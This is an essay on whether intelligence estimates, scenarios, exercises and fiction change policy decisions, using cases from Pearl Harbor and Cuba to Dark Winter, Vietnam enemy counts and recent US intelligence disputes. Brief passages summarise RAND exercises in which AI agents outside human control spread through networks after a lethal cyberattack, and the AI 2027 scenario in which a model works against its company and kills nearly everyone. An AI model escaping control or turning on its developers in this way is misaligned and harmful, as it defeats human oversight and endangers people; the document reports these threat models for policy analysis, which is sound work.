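Nobody has shown that the essay led to the recommendation five months later, and the recommendation doesn't mention it. The best-known public endorsement from anyone close to power came from Ivanka Trump, who praised the essay on social media that September but held no office. Vice President JD Vance has said that he read *AI 2027*, a later scenario by other writers. Members of the commission may well have read the essay, since people who work on AI policy discussed it widely. That would show that the essay reached them, and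 perhaps that they took up its ideas, but not that it changed what they recommended.

The commission could have reached its recommendation without Aschenbrenner. It held a hearing on emerging technologies, including AI, in February 2024, before his essay appeared. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was already common, and in 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in Politico. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, and had his own contacts in the industry. Drafts, staff emails or a commissioner's own account might show whether the idea came from the essay or whether the essay changed anyone's mind.

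### The costs, and the case for going around the system

The most obvious problem with an informal route is that nobody checks the paper first. In 2002 the staff of Douglas Feith, who ran policy at the Pentagon, prepared a briefing that claimed much closer ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda than the CIA believed existed. That September they presented it to Condoleezza Rice's deputy and Vice President Cheney's chief of staff, with a slide criticizing the intelligence agencies' methods that they had left out when they briefed the director of central intelligence. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence of a working relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general called the office's work inappropriate, though not illegal, partly because it hadn't made clear that the intelligence agencies disagreed.

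Informal dealings also leave poor records. Much of what we know about Sachs's meeting with Roosevelt comes from Sachs, and the story of how Meyer's memo reached Reagan comes from Meyer. The restrictions on flights over Cuba show the harm this can do. Officials had let the CIA know that they would reject certain routes, so the agency stopped proposing them. By October officials were arguing, "with some heat" according to McCone's notes, about whether any restrictions existed. Bundy could later claim that Kennedy had approved every flight he was asked to approve.

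Official channels can also keep important information from a leader, even when nobody intends it. CIA's *The Aftermath* includes a report that Kennedy's intelligence advisory board wrote in February 1963. In May 1962 McCone had told analysts to check reports from Cuba against aerial photographs where they could. The analysts took this to mean that they must not publish anything the photographs didn't confirm, even in the president's daily checklist. The board listed 35 examples of reports that together might have given an earlier warning, but acknowledged that they came from a much larger number, some of them plainly false.

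Long-range arguments are especially hard to get to leaders because the agencies put so much of their effort into the day's news. *The State of Strategic Intelligence* (Heidenrich, 2007) cites a survey in which one analyst said the share of time available for long-term work had dropped from 60 percent to 20–25 percent in about fifteen years. An analyst with a theory about the next two decades may be able to get it read only by sending a memo to a sympathetic boss.

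An informal paper is safest when the leader first has someone test it. Tizard gave a calculation that was wrong by a factor of 80 to physicists who could correct it, rather than asking Churchill to build a bomb based on it. McCone's hunch was also testable, and a few photographs eventually settled it. No photograph could show whether the Soviet Union would collapse, but within a week Casey had an easy substitute in Ford's reply, which he could have attached to Meyer's memo before passing it on. It is unknown whether he did, and the distribution list on Ford's paper doesn't include anyone at the White House.

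## What do scenarios and exercises do that estimates do not?

Herbert Meyer and Leopold Aschenbrenner gave readers arguments about where events were heading. Other writers use scenarios, which are connected stories of how events could unfold. In a scenario about Country X, the president loses a border dispute, his cyber unit cuts the neighbour's power in January, and the neighbour fires missiles at the unit's headquarters. A forecast would give only the chance of an outage. In an exercise, people play the neighbour's cabinet, hear that the power is out, and must decide what to do.

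The neighbour's energy minister may learn from an estimate that an outage is unlikely, but she usually won't learn that on the third day she would have to choose between fuel for hospitals and fuel for water pumps. A scenario or an exercise can show her that choice. Neither shows how likely the outage is, though a vivid story may change her sense of the probability.

### Why detail persuades

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone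 and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

The second figure can't correctly be higher than the first, because the break happens whenever both events do. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, called this error the conjunction fallacy. They suggested that the invasion gave readers a cause for the break. People find it easy to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion, and that higher figure raises their estimate for the two events together.

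One objection is that no forecaster contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. Those who read about Poland may have been reminded of a way a break could happen that the other group had overlooked. If so, the other group's estimate was too low and the scenario was useful. But this can't explain every result. When 115 students saw both versions of a simpler question, 58 percent said a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack.

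The error can grow as the story gets longer. Suppose the scenario about Country X has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 percent. A reader who finds every step convincing may feel about 80 percent sure of the ending, although the story is about twice as likely to fail at some step as to happen in full.

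However, the 33 percent applies only to that exact story, and the neighbour could lose power in some other way. If there is a 30 percent chance of an outage when some part of the story doesn't happen, the total chance is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30, or about 53 percent. So it would also be a mistake to dismiss an outcome because one detailed account of it is improbable. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people tend to underrate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, ten independent faults with a 5 percent chance each give a 40 percent chance of at least one, even though no single fault would make a compelling story.

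Kahneman had already seen how little effect a probability can have on its own. In the 1970s, he and Lanir did a classified decision analysis for Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon. Michael Lewis writes in *The Undoing Project* (2016) that they put the added risk of war with Syria, if Henry Kissinger's peace effort failed, at 10 percent. The response was that the difference was small. Kahneman gave up on decision analysis and later told Lewis, "No one ever made a decision because of a number. They need a story."

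### Dark Winter

In June 2001, twelve current and former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, to play the National Security Council in an exercise called Dark Winter. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. In the scenario, terrorists had released smallpox in shopping malls in three cities and infected 3,000 people. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine for 280 million people.

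The exercise's script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), shows that the players got their information from briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video clips of invented television news. Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, wanted smallpox vaccine for all 3.5 million of his state's residents within 72 hours, which would have used more than a quarter of the national supply. An estimate could have reported the size of the stockpile, but the exercise made people decide who would go without vaccine. According to CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*, the exercise also exposed conflicts between federal and state authorities and showed how little leaders knew about the consequences of such an attack.

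Dark Winter reached policymakers. Nunn testified about it to Congress a month later. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism* (2002) records a hearing held that October. In her prepared statement, Senator Mary Landrieu noted that she and a colleague had decided before the attacks of 11 September to hold the hearing. Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes shortly after the attacks and asked for a briefing. Randall Larsen, one of the organizers, took a vial of harmless powder resembling anthrax to his briefings, including one with Cheney, and said that no security officer ever asked about it.

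The effect is harder to establish. Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school that some of the organizers later joined, reports that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of Cheney's briefing. But Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*, a wire story from October 2001, notes that the Clinton administration had already signed a contract for 40 million doses, due in 2004. The Bush administration had just moved delivery up to 2002, and it later expanded the stockpile to 300 million doses.

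The September attacks and the anthrax letters that followed would have made any government worry about biological weapons. Neither pointed to smallpox in particular, so Dark Winter may have influenced which vaccine officials hurried to buy. But specialists had been warning about smallpox for years, and the earlier contract shows that some officials had listened.

The exercise also relied on the doubtful assumption that each patient infected ten others. By the end, its projections had reached 3 million infections and 1 million deaths. At that rate, 3,000 cases lead to 30,000, then 300,000, then 3 million. If each patient infects three others, the third round of spread produces only 81,000 new cases. Michael Lane, who had directed smallpox eradication at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two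 or three people. Supporters of mass vaccination cited exceptions, such as a patient who infected 19 others in a German hospital in 1970.

*Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006), a critique in an anthropology journal, traces the exercise's premises largely to an outbreak in Yugoslavia and argues that the designers ignored the social conditions in which the disease spread. Some of the same organizers ran a transatlantic smallpox exercise in 2005 and assumed that each of the first patients would infect one to three others (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2022).

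Readers of an estimate can question a figure like this before they act on it, but players in an exercise have to respond to the projection in front of them. Few of the players at Andrews knew much about epidemics. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, referred to Dark Winter several times, and the government later planned to vaccinate 10.5 million people in phases, though only about 40,000 civilians got the vaccine. Scientific American reports that the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models.

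### Global Trends

The NIC's Global Trends reports are the best-known official scenarios in the United States. The council began the series in 1997 and published an edition every four or five years, usually around the start of a presidential term. Each looked fifteen to twenty years ahead. The 2021 edition described five possible worlds in 2040, including one in which democracies revive under US leadership and another in which a global food crisis leads to sweeping international cooperation.

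The January 2017 edition contained a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduces travel and slows world trade. The real pandemic began three years earlier, in 2020. The scenario gave Donald Trump's incoming officials a fair picture of what a pandemic could do to the economy, but there is little evidence that they used it, and nobody has shown that it changed their preparations. The pandemic was one detail in one of several scenarios, and the edition gave it no probability and set no task for any particular department.

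In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, and rejected its draft of the next one. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* said the draft had broken analytic standards to promote a political agenda "that ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Breaking standards and opposing the president's priorities are separate charges, since a report can contradict those priorities and still meet every analytic standard. Outsiders would need to see the draft to judge whether it met them.

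Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, denied that the Global Trends series had a political agenda. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told the New York Times that the series' warnings about climate change got in the way of the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels. If they are right, the reports did worry policymakers, but as a political problem.

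### RAND's exercises on advanced AI

RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has long worked for the Pentagon, runs exercises about crises involving artificial general intelligence. Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so busy officials can attend. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which players advise the president after a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer networks worldwide.

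The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but to work with China to lock down networks if the agents were acting alone. Doing both would be very hard, so players wanted the government to get better at tracing such attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications.

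This result is useful and doesn't depend on how likely rogue agents are, but it comes from a small group. Of the 50 participants in the four runs, only 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. The officials included former deputy secretaries and current political appointees and civil servants.

RAND has since run exercises for more policymakers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. Their top priority was better surveillance for outbreaks. RAND's European arm also ran exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI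 safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold in advance.

These reports document what players said they needed. To show that an exercise had an effect, someone would have to find a government that set such a threshold or bought such a surveillance system because of it.

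### AI 2027 and its most senior reader

A small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* online in April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, mostly month by month. OpenBrain's AI systems automate coding and then AI research, China steals one of them, and by late 2027 the company finds evidence that its newest model is working against it. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing China and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of people stays in control.

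AI 2027 combines a scenario that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises with separate forecasts that give probabilities, but most readers probably remember the story. The writers also called the scenario their best guess, which invites people to read it as a prediction. Yet when it came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, had a median date of 2028 for the key advances, a year later than the title suggests. The writers have since revised their dates more than once.

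In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027* and worried about such things. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The interview is good evidence that the scenario reached him and some evidence that he took it seriously, but no known decision can be traced to his reading. It also shows that people can use the same story very differently. Vance gave fear of falling behind China as a reason why pausing might be unwise, but in *AI 2027* that fear leads to the disaster.

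### Films and novels

In 2023 Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and the president had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI that sinks a submarine in the opening scenes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

Biden signed a long executive order on AI that October. The White House had already announced on 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, that it was working on one. Biden had also met AI experts, and Reed said Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard a demonstration of voice cloning. The film may have made Biden more worried or more impatient, but Reed didn't claim that it changed the order.

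The link between a scenario and a policy is clearer in an older case. In June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told Reagan a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

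A novel may even have contributed to the smallpox vaccine stockpile that people credit to Dark Winter. According to *Germs* (2001), by the journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, Bill Clinton was disturbed by *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a genetically engineered virus, and asked officials how realistic it was. In April 1998 he met a group of scientists who favored stockpiling vaccines and drugs. The contract for 40 million doses followed in 2000. Other advisers were also pressing for a stockpile, so the novel's influence is uncertain.

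The film and the novel each led the president to ask whether the story was plausible, but officials and scientists who knew the subject answered him and supplied the evidence for acting.

### Do readers treat scenarios as preparation?

Scenario planners reply to the conjunction experiment that they aren't estimating probabilities. Rich Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Tversky and Kahneman themselves accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. An energy minister who plays through a blackout may discover that her crews can't reach the spare transformers, which is worth knowing even if that blackout never happens.

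Readers still often judge scenarios as predictions. Scientific American wrote that Dark Winter "predicts" up to a million deaths. Even supporters do this, as when the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar, in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, defends Global Trends partly by crediting earlier editions with foreseeing pandemics and increased migration. Planners sometimes encourage this reading. The Canadian think tank CIGI held an exercise with the office that supports Canada's prime minister. The resulting paper, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because they are increasingly plausible, which is an unquantified claim about probability.

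Imagining an event may be enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. People then tended to give the candidate they had imagined winning a better chance. An official who spends two hours fighting rogue AI agents in an exercise might likewise come to see such an event as more likely. RAND could check by asking players to estimate its probability before and after the exercise.

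Preparation costs money, so deciding whether to prepare still requires some estimate of probability. In 2001 Christopher Davis, a former British intelligence officer, compared preparing for bioterrorism to insuring a car, but a driver has to know whether the insurance is worth the price. Suppose spare transformers cost the minister $20 million a year and would save $200 million in a blackout. They are worth buying if the yearly chance of a blackout is above 10 percent. An exercise can test whether the $200 million is realistic, since the spares save nothing if the crews can't install them. She still needs a forecast to estimate the chance of a blackout.

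## When does an assessment change a decision?

An assessment has an effect only if the policymaker would have decided differently without it. Nobody can rerun events without the assessment to check, and the policymaker may exaggerate her foresight when she recounts the decision, or blame the analysts if it turned out badly.

An assessment can also have an effect that historians can't see, such as persuading a decision-maker to keep her existing policy. If the energy minister in the Country X example protects the grid so well that the cyber unit gives up, the analysts who predicted an attack will look wrong.

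Historians can better judge whether an assessment changed a decision when the leader had announced a plan before it arrived. Jimmy Carter promised in his 1976 campaign to withdraw US ground troops from South Korea, and he began to do so as president. The intelligence agencies then sharply raised their estimate of the size of North Korea's army, and in July 1979 Carter suspended the withdrawal. His earlier orders show fairly well what he would have done without the new estimate. But many of his advisers, along with generals and members of Congress, had opposed the withdrawal from the start, so the estimate may have changed Carter's mind or given him a respectable way to give in to them.

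### The argument that analysis seldom matters

The intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin argued in 2017 that strategic analysis, meaning judgments about large questions such as where a country is heading, has little influence on American foreign policy. In his account, policymakers assess a situation themselves before they act, so analysts who assess the same situation duplicate a step that policymakers take anyway. The analysis is redundant if it matches the policymakers' own assessment, and they follow their own if it doesn't.

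The 1990 National Intelligence Estimate on Yugoslavia predicted that the country would stop functioning as a federal state within a year and would probably break up within two. War began the following summer. The estimate was right, but US policy hardly changed. Senior officials were busy with German reunification and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The estimate also concluded that the United States and its allies could do little to hold Yugoslavia together, so even officials who believed it had no obvious reason to act.

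In *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy*, a Yale Journal of International Affairs interview from around the Iraq war's tenth anniversary, Paul Pillar makes a similar case about the biggest decisions. Pillar, who supervised the agencies' joint work on the Middle East before the war, argues that leaders view the world mostly through gut feeling, their own theories of how great powers behave, and their national culture. They also have to weigh resources, conflicting goals and support at home, and analysts can't tell them which goal should come first. On Iraq, he says, the administration held no meetings and wrote no option papers about whether the war was a good idea. If so, an estimate could not have changed the decision at any stage.

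Roger George, a former colleague of Pillar's, reviewed his 2011 book in *In Defense of Irrelevance* and found him convincing on timing. The White House was planning the war by the summer of 2002, before the estimate on Iraq's weapons came out in October. But George also notes that Pillar shared responsibility for managing that estimate. That gives Pillar an obvious interest in concluding that it made no difference.

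Each step of Marrin's argument has exceptions. Policymakers don't always have their own view, especially of an unfamiliar country or a new technology. Pillar himself credits the agencies with identifying al-Qaeda as a threat years before 2001 and helping guide policy on it.

An assessment can also change a decision when it agrees with what the decision-maker already believes. Suppose the energy minister thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the unit is preparing an attack, and she will spend money only if the chance reaches 75 percent. The analysts agree with her, based on separate evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the unit is preparing an attack as if it isn't. Her odds double from 3:2 to 3:1, or 75 percent, so she orders spare transformers.

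Whether policymakers prefer their own view when analysts disagree depends on how easily they can dismiss the evidence. A report that enemy ships will arrive at a particular island next week is harder to ignore than a prediction about Yugoslavia.

### Pearl Harbor and Midway

American officials had general warnings before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. E-International Relations' *On the Role of Intelligence in the Pacific Theater* describes most of them as strategic, such as a January 1941 letter, prepared by a rear admiral, which said that a war might well open with a surprise attack on the fleet there. In late November Washington sent commanders a "war warning", but it named the Philippines and other places in Asia as possible targets. Specific signs came only on the morning of the attack. A destroyer reported attacking a submarine near the harbor entrance, and radar operators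 reported a large group of aircraft, but the officer who took their call told them not to worry.

Six months later the Navy did much better. Codebreakers in Hawaii under Commander Joseph Rochefort concluded that the Japanese fleet would soon attack a place code-named "AF", which they believed was the American base at Midway. To check, they had the base radio an unencrypted report that its water plant had broken down. They then read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

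Navy officials in Washington interpreted the evidence differently. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020), a naval codebreaker's posthumously published account, records the case for acting on Rochefort's version. If the fleet got ready for 3 June and nothing happened, it would look silly but still have time to refuel and return to its stations, whereas the Navy would have no excuse if the Japanese came and it was not ready. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Pacific Fleet's commander, agreed. He recalled one carrier force from the South Pacific, and the carrier *Yorktown* joined it on 2 June after hurried repairs. In the battle that followed, American planes sank four Japanese carriers.

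The warning's effect is unusually clear, because the ships had been thousands of miles away and Nimitz had little reason to gather them near Midway without it. Although Rochefort was right, the Navy removed him from his post that October, after a campaign by the Washington officials he had contradicted. Safford takes Rochefort's side, so his account of the officials' motives calls for some caution.

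The political scientist Erik Dahl has compared Pearl Harbor and Midway to find out why some warnings work. According to a review of his book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he thinks preventing a surprise attack takes both a precise warning and a leader willing to listen, and that Pearl Harbor lacked both. A second review, from Air University Press, puts more weight on the leader. By its account, analysts presented information before both battles, and the main difference was how the commanders responded.

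The agencies need better spies and codebreakers if the warnings were too vague, but they need to win the commanders' trust first if the commanders weren't listening. Comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway can't settle which mattered more, because Midway had both a precise warning and a receptive commander. The country was also at war by then, and Nimitz had his job because the Navy had dismissed his predecessor after Pearl Harbor. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) argues that the outcomes depended on two men, one of whom persuaded Nimitz that he could trust the analysis.

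### The photographs of October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is a better test of how much precision matters, because the leader stayed the same. In August 1962 President Kennedy heard his CIA director's suspicion that Soviet missiles might be going to Cuba and did little about it. On 16 October his aides showed him photographs of the missile sites, and six days later he announced a naval blockade of the island.

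We can be fairly sure the photographs had an effect, since Kennedy had been resisting calls for military action until he saw them. But they did not determine how he should respond. His advisers had all seen the same evidence and still spent most of the week arguing about whether to bomb the sites, invade or impose a blockade.

Kennedy had also limited his own choices by publicly warning in September that the United States would act if Cuba became a base for offensive weapons. On the first day of the crisis, he remarked that he should have said he didn't care. Without that warning, the same photographs might have led only to a diplomatic protest.

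Even this evidence required some trust. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later wrote that the site looked to him like a field cleared for a farm or the basement of a house, and that he had to take the analysts' word for it. A sceptical president could have refused. But that would have been much harder than rejecting a hunch, because the analysts could point to individual trailers and launchers and compare them with known Soviet equipment.

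Marrin's argument concerns strategic judgments, while the decisions at Midway and over Cuba depended on the location of ships and missiles. These cases therefore don't refute him, but they do show that his conclusion doesn't extend to intelligence in general. A leader is more likely to act on a specific fact that he can't get elsewhere, especially if he has already decided what such a fact would mean.

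### What leaders notice about an adversary

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied what evidence leaders and intelligence agencies use to judge an adversary's intentions, which are much harder to observe than its missiles. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she examined more than 30,000 documents on three cases: Carter's view of the Soviet Union in the late 1970s, Ronald Reagan's view of it in his second term, and Neville Chamberlain's view of Nazi Germany.

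One theory she tested predicts that everyone will watch the adversary's military strength. Another predicts that everyone will watch actions whose consequences a bluffing government would avoid, such as invading a country or signing a binding arms treaty. She found mixed support for these theories and strong support for her own, selective attention, which predicts that leaders and agencies will look at different things.

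Leaders pay most attention to information that is vivid or fits their existing theories, such as their impressions of a foreign leader they have met. Intelligence agencies pay most attention to weapons and troops. Yarhi-Milo says this is partly because agencies spend years counting tanks and missiles, which are hard to hide, and use that expertise when someone asks about intentions. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* summarizes her view that leaders rely heavily on personal meetings and often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

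In the invented case, the agencies might tell the energy minister that the cyber unit has doubled in size and is therefore more dangerous. Her prime minister has just had dinner with Country X's president, who seemed frank and tired of the dispute. More detail about the unit's size probably won't change the prime minister's mind. The analysts would do better to explain what the president told other visitors before he broke earlier promises.

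Leaders' impressions of their adversaries can mislead them, but they can also be worth heeding. Chamberlain came back from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing he could rely on the man's word. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev partly through their meetings, and saw the change in Soviet policy sooner than many of his analysts did. Yarhi-Milo deliberately leaves open whether the observers were right. Her cases are few, and all involve democracies judging undemocratic rivals, but they explain why a leader can receive an agency's assessment of intentions and not believe it.

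### How close should analysts be to policymakers?

Analysts who are ignored can respond by working more closely with policymakers, but this has risks. According to Davis's *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, Sherman Kent saw in 1949 that analysts who get too close to policymakers risk losing their independence and depth, while those who stay too far away don't learn what policymakers need. Kent leaned toward distance. In a passage Griffin quotes, he wanted analysts to stand behind the doers "with the book opened at the right page" and to analyze alternatives on request without indicating a choice.

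By the 1990s many people thought the agencies had kept too much distance from policymakers. Several reviews found that policymakers outside the Defense Department often considered intelligence analysis unhelpful and turned to the press, think tanks and their own staffs instead. Robert Gates, a career analyst who went on to run the CIA, argued that intelligence officers had to be "down in the trenches with the policymakers" to give them anything relevant or timely. Davis told a commission chaired by Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, that an analyst in no danger of being politicized was probably not doing his job. The commission agreed, concluding in 1996 that irrelevance was a greater danger than politicization.

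Davis argued that if a president wants to pursue a policy that analysts think will fail, they should tell him the odds are poor and then help him improve them. He did not consider this politicization, which he defined as setting aside standards of objectivity to support a policy or a world view. By that definition, slanting a paper against the president's policy is also politicization.

Analysts and policymakers who work closely together disagree more often, and some of their disagreements are reasonable. Davis (2003), in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, observes that an analyst who puts the odds against something at three to one is ready to move on to the next question. An official trying to achieve or prevent it may find one chance in four well worth pursuing. Davis thought officials were entitled to question the evidence, change the question and send analysts back for another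 look. He wrote this in January 2003, when the Pentagon was disputing the CIA's view that Iraq had no close ties to al-Qaeda.

Asking analysts to recheck only unwelcome findings can slant the results, even when each request is reasonable. Suppose analysts study 100 possible links between hostile groups, of which 50 are real, and they misjudge one in five of the real links and one in five of the false ones. They report 50 links, of which 40 are real. A policymaker who expects to find links accepts those 50 findings but asks for a second review of the 50 cases where analysts found no link. A new team with the same error rate then reports 16 more links, of which eight are real. False alarms have risen from 10 to 18, and missed links have fallen from 10 to two. The total is still 20 errors, but 18 of them now support what the policymaker expected.

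Nobody in this example has lied or bullied anyone. The result might even be worthwhile if missing a link is far more dangerous than imagining one, but not if a false link could help start a war. Davis relied on high standards of evidence and argument to protect analysts' integrity, but all of these papers could meet them, so the policymaker would also have to send back some of the papers he liked.

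### Why leaders bend intelligence

Some leaders try to change the text of assessments they dislike, even though they are free to ignore them and interfering risks a scandal. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner 2008) attributes this to domestic politics. A leader who has publicly committed to a controversial policy needs to persuade doubters at home, and intelligence agencies are useful for this because people assume they have secret information that nobody else can check.

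In Rovner's theory, a leader who faces little opposition, or has not yet committed himself, tends to ignore unwelcome intelligence. Once he has publicly committed himself and opposition is growing, he has a reason to want the agencies' support. Rovner distinguishes direct pressure, in which officials intervene to change particular conclusions, from indirect pressure, in which they signal the answer they want.

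The second kind is hard to prove. George points out that two official investigations found no politicization of the prewar intelligence on Iraq, while Pillar considers it blatant. They may disagree partly about what counts as politicization. Analysts told investigators that nobody had pressed them to change their judgments, which is good evidence against direct pressure but weaker evidence that they didn't know which answers would be welcome.

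Rovner tested his theory on three pairs of cases, including the American and British responses to intelligence on Iraq. The Vietnam pair is useful because both cases involve the same president, Lyndon Johnson. In June 1964 the CIA's Board of National Estimates doubted that the loss of South Vietnam would quickly bring down most of its neighbours, which undercut a main argument for fighting there. The Johnson administration ignored the paper. Three years later, when half a million American troops were committed to the war and opposition was growing, the administration took a much closer interest in the conclusions of an estimate.

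### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

The 1967 dispute was about how many people were fighting for the Communist side in South Vietnam. The number mattered because the US strategy was to kill or capture enemy fighters faster than the enemy could replace them. War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong* reports that the US military command in Saigon consistently put the total somewhat under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who had been studying captured documents, thought the number was far higher, and the CIA initially argued for a total closer to 500,000.

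Much of the gap came from how each side counted the self-defense militia, villagers who usually fought part-time and often had no guns. The command wanted to leave them out, arguing that they had little military value and that adding them would make the enemy seem to have grown when only the method of counting had changed. The CIA replied that the militia laid mines and booby traps, which caused many American casualties.

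Both positions were defensible, but the command had another motive. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, its deputy commander, warned in a cable that the higher figure would contradict the "image of success" the command had been projecting. He expected the press to draw a gloomy conclusion whatever explanation came with the number.

The CIA gave way in September. The final estimate, in November, put the enemy's military force at 223,000 to 248,000. It listed political organizers separately and described the militia in words, but gave no current number for it. Anyone who looked only for a total would find a figure that left out the militia and that the command could accept.

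In the autumn of 1967, the White House was trying to convince the public that the Vietnam War was going well. The New York Times' *Lyndon Johnson's War Propaganda* (2017) describes this "Optimism Campaign", which Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, coordinated in Washington. At the end of January 1968, Communist forces attacked cities and bases across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, and public confidence in the official account collapsed.

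The case supports Rovner's theory, but the clearest pressure on the CIA came from the military command, which had its own reputation to protect, and not from Johnson in person. The command and the White House both wanted to show progress, so their influence is hard to separate. Whoever was most responsible, policy influenced the estimate more than the reverse, because Johnson had already chosen his strategy and the number mattered mainly for defending it.

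We also can't assume that the higher figure would have prevented the surprise at Tet, because the agencies could have counted every armed villager and still not known when and where the attack would come.

### The Tren de Aragua assessment

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that allows the government to deport citizens of a hostile nation without the usual hearings. He applied it to alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, and claimed that the gang was acting at the direction of Venezuela's government. The intelligence agencies had studied that question, and opponents soon challenged his claim in court. In Rovner's terms, the president had made a public commitment and faced strong domestic opposition.

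The agencies had already doubted the claim in February. After that finding leaked, the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, asked the NIC to reexamine the question. Its memo of 7 April concluded that the Venezuelan government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed, because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members move to the United States.

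Emails that became public in May show that the chief of staff had asked for some rewriting so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. The main judgment stayed the same despite the request. By Davis's standard, it was legitimate to ask for a second look at the evidence, but requesting changes because of how opponents might use the text is much harder to defend.

In mid-May, about a week after the government released the memo in response to a public records request, Gabbard dismissed Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, and officials accused Collins of political bias and of working against the administration. Her critics, including senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, thought she was punishing the two for an unwelcome conclusion.

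The timing alone can't prove the critics right, because Gabbard was also angry about leaks, and senior analysts can have political biases. But her office did not publish evidence of bias or identify a mistake in the memo's reasoning. The memo also included the FBI's view, which partly helped the administration and which someone trying to sabotage the president's case would be unlikely to include.

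The memo had no known effect on the deportation policy. The first flights had left three weeks before the council finished it, and the administration kept defending the president's claim. The memo mainly affected the public argument, because opponents could now cite the government's own analysts.

### The damage assessment on Iran

On 22 June 2025 American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" them. Within days journalists obtained a preliminary report in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) judged, with low confidence, that the attack had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months.

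The White House called the report wrong and blamed the leak on someone trying to discredit the president. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, stressed that it was preliminary and that the analysts had little confidence in it. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, said that new intelligence showed severe damage and that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In July a Pentagon spokesman put the setback at one to two years.

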